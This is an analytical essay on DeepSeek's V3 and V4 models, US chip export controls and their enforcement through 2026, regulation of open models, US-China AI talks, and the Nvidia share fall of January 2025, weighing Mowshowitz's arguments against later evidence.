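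The fellows drew different lessons from V4. McGuire thought the controls were working, because DeepSeek had not closed the gap and admitted that it lacked the chips to serve V4's larger version widely. Michael Horowitz thought the gap was the wrong measure, because V4 was open and at least four times cheaper than its American competitors, and a model that is good enough may spread further than the best one. Jessica Brandt wanted sanctions on companies that copy American models.

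McGuire's reading is reasonable, but a steady gap is weak evidence for it, because nobody knows how far China would have come with free access to chips. Amodei predicted that the controls would greatly widen the difference in computing power with the next generation of clusters, but so far the gap between the models has not widened to match. One possible reason is that chips are getting past the controls. US officials say that DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Blackwells, the Nvidia generation after Hopper, and DeepSeek's report does not name the chips. The gap may also have narrowed since. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), published in September, reports that a smaller model scored 74.2% on a software engineering test, level with Anthropic's Opus 5 at 74.0% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 73.0%.

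Another possible reason is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it suspected DeepSeek of doing this. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of distillation on an "industrial scale", according to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, 2026). Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026), one US official called it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

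If the accusation is right, it weakens the claim that scarcity made DeepSeek efficient, because some of the saving came from research that American companies had paid for. McGuire put that saving at hundreds of millions of dollars or even billions. Distillation would not change how much computation V3's final run needed, but it would mean that chip controls alone can't maintain the gap, since a lab that is behind can learn from the leader's models without having the same chips.

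### The rules in December 2026

US policy on chip sales has changed direction several times since Mowshowitz wrote. The Trump administration halted sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher, in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. It then approved the more powerful H200 and took a 25% tariff on the sales. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the Bureau of Industry and Security, pressed his staff to speed up approvals, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. But Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that only a very small quantity of the chips had reached China and Hong Kong, as reported by Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*.

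In November 2026 Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company would stop selling H200s in China, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The US government had not withdrawn its approval, as the headline of Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) shows.

The same month, the Commerce Department closed a gap that Brookings had pointed out in January 2025. Chinese companies could legally rent chips abroad that they could not buy, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. The department now treats remote access to powerful chips as an export, and companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access. These dates come from AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), which also relays an estimate by SemiAnalysis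 that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. If each chip, with its cooling and networking, draws 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, that is between 750,000 and a million chips. Amodei had thought a million would be hard to smuggle. The policy now resembles what Mowshowitz recommended, but it follows long stretches of weak enforcement and reversals, so events since 2024 don't show how well strong controls would work.

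### Regulating a cheap open model

In the December post, Mowshowitz also discusses a worry about domestic regulation. If a model like V3 can be trained for $5.5 million, how can a government regulate such models without burdening every start-up? And if DeepSeek gives its models away and the United States has no leverage over it, can the country do anything except race ahead and hope?

Mowshowitz answered "Not so fast". He thought it was too early to assume much about what V3 could do or how larger training runs would turn out. He admitted that the model put regulators in a difficult position, but he refused to excuse anyone from rules on safety, transparency or liability. He thought things had got harder and that giving up would make them worse. He gave a reason to persist more than an answer to the worry, because such rules bind American companies and have little effect on one in Hangzhou.

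On 29 January Mowshowitz defended regulating only AI models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, an approach used in many proposals that spares small companies. He argued that these thresholds still made sense because more computation still produced better models. That is right about the most capable models, which still take the most computation to train. But V3's training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, well below two such thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes a "systemic risk" above 10²⁵, and President Biden's executive order of 2023, which Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports above 10²⁶. As methods improve, training a model with any particular dangerous ability will at some point take less computation than a fixed threshold, and Mowshowitz's defence does not address this.

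Mowshowitz considered how a government could restrict a model that anyone can already download, though he didn't want it to do so at the time. It could make hosting the model illegal. Most companies, research laboratories, cloud providers and individuals would then stop hosting it, but determined people would still have copies. Stopping them would require the kind of enforcement governments use against violent crime or terrorism, and he warned his readers that they would not like it. A ban would reduce ordinary misuse but offer little protection if a single copy can do great harm.

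In January 2025 Mowshowitz welcomed the news that DeepSeek had signed voluntary safety commitments drawn up by a Chinese government-backed institute. These include safety testing and research on loss of control but aren't legally binding. In December 2025 he found no mention of safety testing in DeepSeek's paper on V3.2, a later open model. He called the company irresponsible, since nobody can recall an open model after its release.

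### "Pick Up the Phone"

American rules cannot reach DeepSeek, so Mowshowitz's remaining answer in the December post is an agreement with China. He argued that unless the two governments worked together, neither would have any leverage over many of the most important decisions about AI. He summed this up as "Pick Up the Phone", a phrase he repeats across his posts. He expected the alternative, a race, to lead to bad choices even if it went fairly well.

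A government can restrict a rival's technology and negotiate with it at the same time. In the 1970s, the United States and its allies blocked sales of advanced computers to the Soviet Union while the two superpowers negotiated limits on nuclear missiles. Controls may even help negotiations by giving the rival something to bargain for.

Talks would be difficult because China would want something in return, most obviously more chips. On 29 January Mowshowitz called the controls America's "best edge against China" and described dropping them as surrender, which leaves little room to trade them. He didn't say what else the United States should offer. Amodei's version of the argument is even harder to combine with talks, because China has little reason to help secure a lasting American lead.

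Mowshowitz's best reply is that the two governments have some interests in common. The Communist Party wants to keep control of what AI tells people, and open models make that difficult. DeepSeek's website censored R1's answers on forbidden subjects, but the same model answered freely when users ran it on their own machines. He doubted the party would keep allowing open releases as models grew more capable. An agreement to limit such releases could therefore suit China without any concession on chips. This is a guess about the party's priorities, and DeepSeek was still releasing model weights in 2026, when it published V4.

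The two governments have since begun to talk. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents after a summit in September 2026. In November, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, even though, according to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026), Washington had tightened the rules on overseas data centres shortly before the trip.

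The new controls did not prevent talks, but the talks have so far produced few commitments. Thorbecke (2026) wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said the two sides had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that none of the written statements released after the meeting included that agreement.

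## The market fall of January 2025 as a test of the analysis

DeepSeek released V3 and its cost figure on 26 December 2024, and Mowshowitz published his post on 31 December. R1 came out on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek's phone app, available since 11 January, then rose past ChatGPT to lead Apple's US App Store by Monday 27 January.

That day Nvidia's shares fell by just under 17%, to $118.42. In the Reuters report *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*, Carew, Cooper and Banerjee put the loss in market value at $593 billion, the largest one-day loss for any company on Wall Street. The Edge Singapore carried Bloomberg's figure of $589 billion. The previous record, about $279 billion, was also Nvidia's. On Tuesday the shares rose 8.8% according to Jin's *Should have bought during the crash*, or 8.9% according to Nukta. Because the rise started from a lower price,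 it recovered only about 43% of Monday's loss.

The December post made no market forecast, so the fall can't confirm or refute one. It can still test the analysis, but three claims need separating:

- Investors misread the $5.576 million figure.
- The fall was a mistake about future demand for chips.
- The December post had supplied the correction in advance.

### The misread figure

Press reports that day mixed up both the models and the kinds of cost. McKenna (2025), in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*, wrote that DeepSeek had developed its new model in two months for under $6 million, about 3% to 5% of the reported cost of OpenAI's o1, and that the model matched o1 on several tests. But it was R1 that matched o1, and the $6 million was the cost of V3's final training run. NBC Los Angeles compared the same sum with the billions that large US technology companies were spending on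 AI as a whole. Reuters correctly attached the figure to V3 but dated the model's launch to 10 January, two weeks too late.

Investors could read a better account that same week from the brokerage Bernstein. ANI's *DeepSeek looks fantastic but not a miracle* reported Bernstein's view that DeepSeek had not "built OpenAI" for $5 million and that the panic on social media seemed overblown. In a longer extract in MacroBusiness' *Deepseek. Don’t panic!* (2025), Bernstein distinguishes V3 from R1 and warns that the figure leaves out other costs.

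The press was clearly confused about the figure, but the effect of that confusion on share prices is harder to establish because nobody surveyed the sellers. A seller could have understood the figure and still concluded that the world would need fewer chips, since V3 was several times cheaper to train than comparable American models and R1 was cheap to use. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), a paper by an economist at Italy's central bank, lists R1 at $2.19 per million output tokens and OpenAI's o1-preview at $60. The misreading probably made the fall worse, but the evidence doesn't show that it caused the fall.

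### A month-old number

The cost figure had been public for a month when the market fell, so it does not easily explain the date of the fall. UBS's *Tech stocks slide on DeepSeek concerns* noted that V3 had already been efficient in December. R1's release did not move prices immediately either. Two days later, on 22 January, American AI shares rallied because President Trump had announced Stargate, a private plan to invest $500 billion in AI infrastructure.

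Public attention to DeepSeek changed more than the facts about it did. Yue Zhao (2025) found in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* that US Google searches for DeepSeek jumped when R1 came out, then climbed steadily to a peak on 28 January. Fortune (2025) reported that talk about the model grew over the weekend before the market fall.

The market's delay is defensible. A cheap chat model threatens American companies less than a cheap foundation for a model that rivals o1 does, so V3's training cost mattered more once R1 was released. The app then showed that the public would use a Chinese model. On 27 January Mowshowitz acknowledged that the app's popularity was new, but he thought investors should already have taken most of the rest into account, and he didn't believe they had.

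Mowshowitz's December post would not have corrected investors who misread the six-million-dollar figure, because it repeated the figure without mentioning that it left out research compute. He published his fuller warning and his argument about total demand for chips in a single post on the day of the fall. His December doubts about V3's quality would have kept a reader from treating V3 as Sonnet's equal, but by late January investors were worried about R1.

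### Cheaper AI and the demand for chips

Brian Jacobsen, an economist at Annex Wealth Management, told Reuters that if DeepSeek's methods were as good as they seemed, the world might need fewer chips, power plants and data centres. The usual reply was the Jevons paradox, named after William Stanley Jevons, the nineteenth-century British economist who observed that when technical progress lets people use a resource more efficiently, they may use more of it in total. Fortune (2025) published this argument on the day of the fall. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, posted that use of AI would "skyrocket" as the technology became cheaper.

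Whether the paradox holds depends on how strongly customers respond to price. Suppose new methods cut the chip time for a given piece of AI work to a tenth, and the price falls by the same proportion. Total chip use then rises only if customers buy more than ten times as much work. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, ε. If the amount of work bought is proportional to price⁻ᵋ, total chip use is proportional to (chip time per piece of work)¹⁻ᵋ, so a fall in chip time per piece raises total use only if ε is above 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, customers buy about 3.2 times as much work, and chip use falls by about two-thirds. With an elasticity of 1.5, they buy about 32 times as much, and chip use roughly triples.

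On 27 January, Mowshowitz wrote that cheaper AI would reduce demand for chips if AI were close to the limit of its abilities and people had only a fixed set of uses for it. He thought this view failed to account even for what existing models could do. He expected the large companies to want more chips than before, both to train better models and to serve many more users. One commentator objected that a sufficiently efficient model could run on everyone's laptop. Mowshowitz replied that DeepSeek's models were nowhere near that efficient, and that people who wanted the best results would still need powerful hardware.

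Mowshowitz added that Nvidia could have sold every chip it made in either case. This makes Nvidia's sales in the following months a weaker test of his argument, because sales limited by supply would have kept growing for a while even if DeepSeek had reduced demand somewhat.

Greater use of chips also need not mean greater profits for shareholders. Kent Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons* called it "more of a stretch" to think that the paradox would rescue the big technology companies. Customers may use far more AI while competition between suppliers keeps prices close to cost, in which case the gains go to the customers.

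Demand did not slump. Nvidia took in $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 and $82 billion in the same period a year later, according to Taboga. Most of that money comes from chips for data centres, so it also gives a rough measure of spending on them. In October 2026 Taboga wrote that demand for AI chips had not declined after R1. He also estimated traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' requests to many companies' models:

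| Week beginning | Tokens per week, all models | Closed models of four leading US laboratories | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 trillion | 0.34 trillion | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 trillion | 4.61 trillion | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 trillion | 13.19 trillion | 23% |

Total traffic grew more than a hundredfold in eighteen months. The American laboratories lost most of their share but still handled nearly forty times as many tokens as before. Taboga calls this the Jevons paradox in practice.

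The figures are consistent with the paradox but don't show that falling prices caused the growth. OpenRouter is only one marketplace, and some of the growth may reflect its own rising popularity. Reasoning models and agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) also use many more tokens per task, so chip use could have risen without any fall in price. Chip demand did not collapse within eighteen months, however. An investor who sold on 27 January because growth might be slower than expected could still have been right, since nobody knows how fast Nvidia would have grown without DeepSeek.

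Most analysts defended Nvidia at the time, and according to NBC Los Angeles none had downgraded its shares. *Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff* (Confino, 2025) reported a common view that the reaction was overdone. Some of the reasoning was poor. Daniel Morgan of Synovus Trust, which held almost a million Nvidia shares, told Reuters that DeepSeek's model was for phones and personal computers, not data centres, but both V3 and R1 need a large cluster to run well. On 29 January, Mowshowitz quoted better evidence from Morgan Stanley, which had asked people in the industry and heard consistently that DeepSeek was not changing their plans to buy chips.

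### Other explanations

Some rival explanations don't involve the cost figure. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator whom Mowshowitz quoted, suggested that traders expected harsher limits on Nvidia's foreign sales, or that a strong free model would make it harder for American laboratories to raise money, leaving Nvidia with fewer customers. Others pointed to Trump's threat of tariffs of up to 100% on chips from Taiwan, where Nvidia has its chips made. Deutsche Bank cited general nervousness before the large technology companies reported their earnings that week.

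Vertiv, which builds equipment for data centres, fell 29.9%, and the power companies Vistra and Constellation fell 28.3% and 20.8%. Limits on chip exports would not reduce the electricity that American data centres use, so the fear of sanctions can explain at most part of Nvidia's loss. Tariffs are also a poor explanation, because Apple depends on Taiwanese factories for its chips too, and its shares rose 3.2%. Trump's threat came after trading had closed on Monday, and Nvidia's price did not react to it. Mowshowitz thought it unlikely that insiders had sold in advance, as some people suspected, because investors already knew part of the threat and had reason to treat it as a bluff.

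A later episode helps with the question of competition. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model close to the best American ones but not especially cheap. Taboga compared share prices around the two releases (changes in per cent):

| | 24–27 January 2025 (R1) | 15–17 July 2026 (Kimi K3) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17.0 | −4.6 |
| Philadelphia semiconductor index | −9.1 | −5.8 |
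| Meta | +1.9 | −5.2 |
| Alphabet | −4.2 | −6.5 |
| Microsoft | −2.1 | −0.5 |
| Amazon | +0.2 | −3.0 |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0 | −3.1 |

The Nasdaq 100 fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies had the largest losses. In 2026 these were two Chinese rivals, Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai), which fell 35.1%, and MiniMax, which fell 17.1%. If fear of a new competitor had been the main cause in January 2025, one would expect Meta, which also published open models, to have fallen, but it rose. The comparison suggests that low cost hurt the chipmakers. Taboga warns that neither set of figures measures the effect of a release alone. Both periods were during an earnings season, and the July 2026 period also coincided with a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran.

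On 27 January, Mowshowitz argued that the fall was fundamentally about "the vibes". In his account, people had bought Nvidia partly for its earnings and prospects, and partly because the price was rising and they feared missing out. DeepSeek damaged that mood. Some holders had also bought with borrowed money and had to sell once the price dropped, which pushed it down further. He thought some decline was reasonable for companies that now faced stronger Chinese competition, but that the fall was excessive. He disclosed that he had bought more Nvidia shares that day, which gave him a financial stake in that view.

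A few prices support Mowshowitz. Bitcoin, which has no obvious connection with the cost of training a language model, had dropped 5.4% in 24 hours when he wrote. Palantir, whose software business should benefit from cheaper models, was down 7% by mid-afternoon. The power companies Vistra and Constellation had been among the best-performing large American shares of 2024, so they could have fallen because investors lost enthusiasm. But lower expected demand for data centres would also hurt them, and the two explanations are hard to separate. Forced selling would explain both the depth of the fall and the quick rebound, though Mowshowitz gave no figures for how much occurred.

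### Was the fall irrational?

The most careful measurement is a preliminary study by Yue Zhao of Singapore Management University, which covers the six trading days from 21 to 28 January. It compares each company's return with the return a standard model would predict from the movement of the whole market and from the differences between large and small companies and between cheap and expensive shares. AI providers and their hardware suppliers did 4.6% worse than predicted. That average includes the Stargate rally and Tuesday's rebound, so it understates Monday's fall.

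Zhao also looked at companies that might use AI, counting how often their managers had mentioned generative AI in earnings calls in 2023 and 2024. The half that mentioned it most did about 1.2% better than the other half, a gain of roughly $200 billion across 733 companies, and continued to do well over the following month. We would expect this if investors had reasoned that cheap open models were good for buyers of AI and bad for its suppliers. Investors' mood alone would not easily explain the pattern, although it could still have made the suppliers' losses too large.

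The market's reaction was unusual for a new model. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examined 29 dates connected with major releases and found that the shares most exposed to AI usually did better around those dates than the least exposed. The study treats R1's release and the fall of 27 January as separate events, but its average can't show how much of the fall was justified.

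Nvidia's later success doesn't settle whether investors misjudged the evidence either, because a share price reflects several possible futures, weighted by how likely investors think they are. For example, if a share will be worth $160 if demand for chips keeps growing and $60 if it slumps, raising the chance of a slump from 17% to 42% lowers the share's value from $143 to $118. Those are roughly Nvidia's prices before and after the fall. Even if demand then grows, the investors who thought a slump 42% likely may have judged the evidence well. Nvidia was also trading at 56 times its annual earnings, so most of its value depended on profits many years away, and a modest change in expected growth could change the price a lot.

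The rebound is somewhat better evidence of an overreaction, because so little had changed by Tuesday. But investors may reasonably change their minds after a night spent studying an unfamiliar company. The technology analyst Ben Thompson described Monday's fall as a short-run shock and considered the long-run outlook good. Mowshowitz objected that share prices should already reflect the long run, so if Thompson was right about the future, the shares had moved in the wrong direction.

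In *DeepSought*, from January 2026, Siegler called the episode "more of a hiccup" than a turning point. In *DeepSeek v3.2 Is Okay And Cheap But Slow*, from December 2025, Mowshowitz still considered the reaction irrational but added that other factors had driven much of the move. He did not name them or estimate their share. The larger their share, the less we can infer from the fall about how investors understood DeepSeek's costs.
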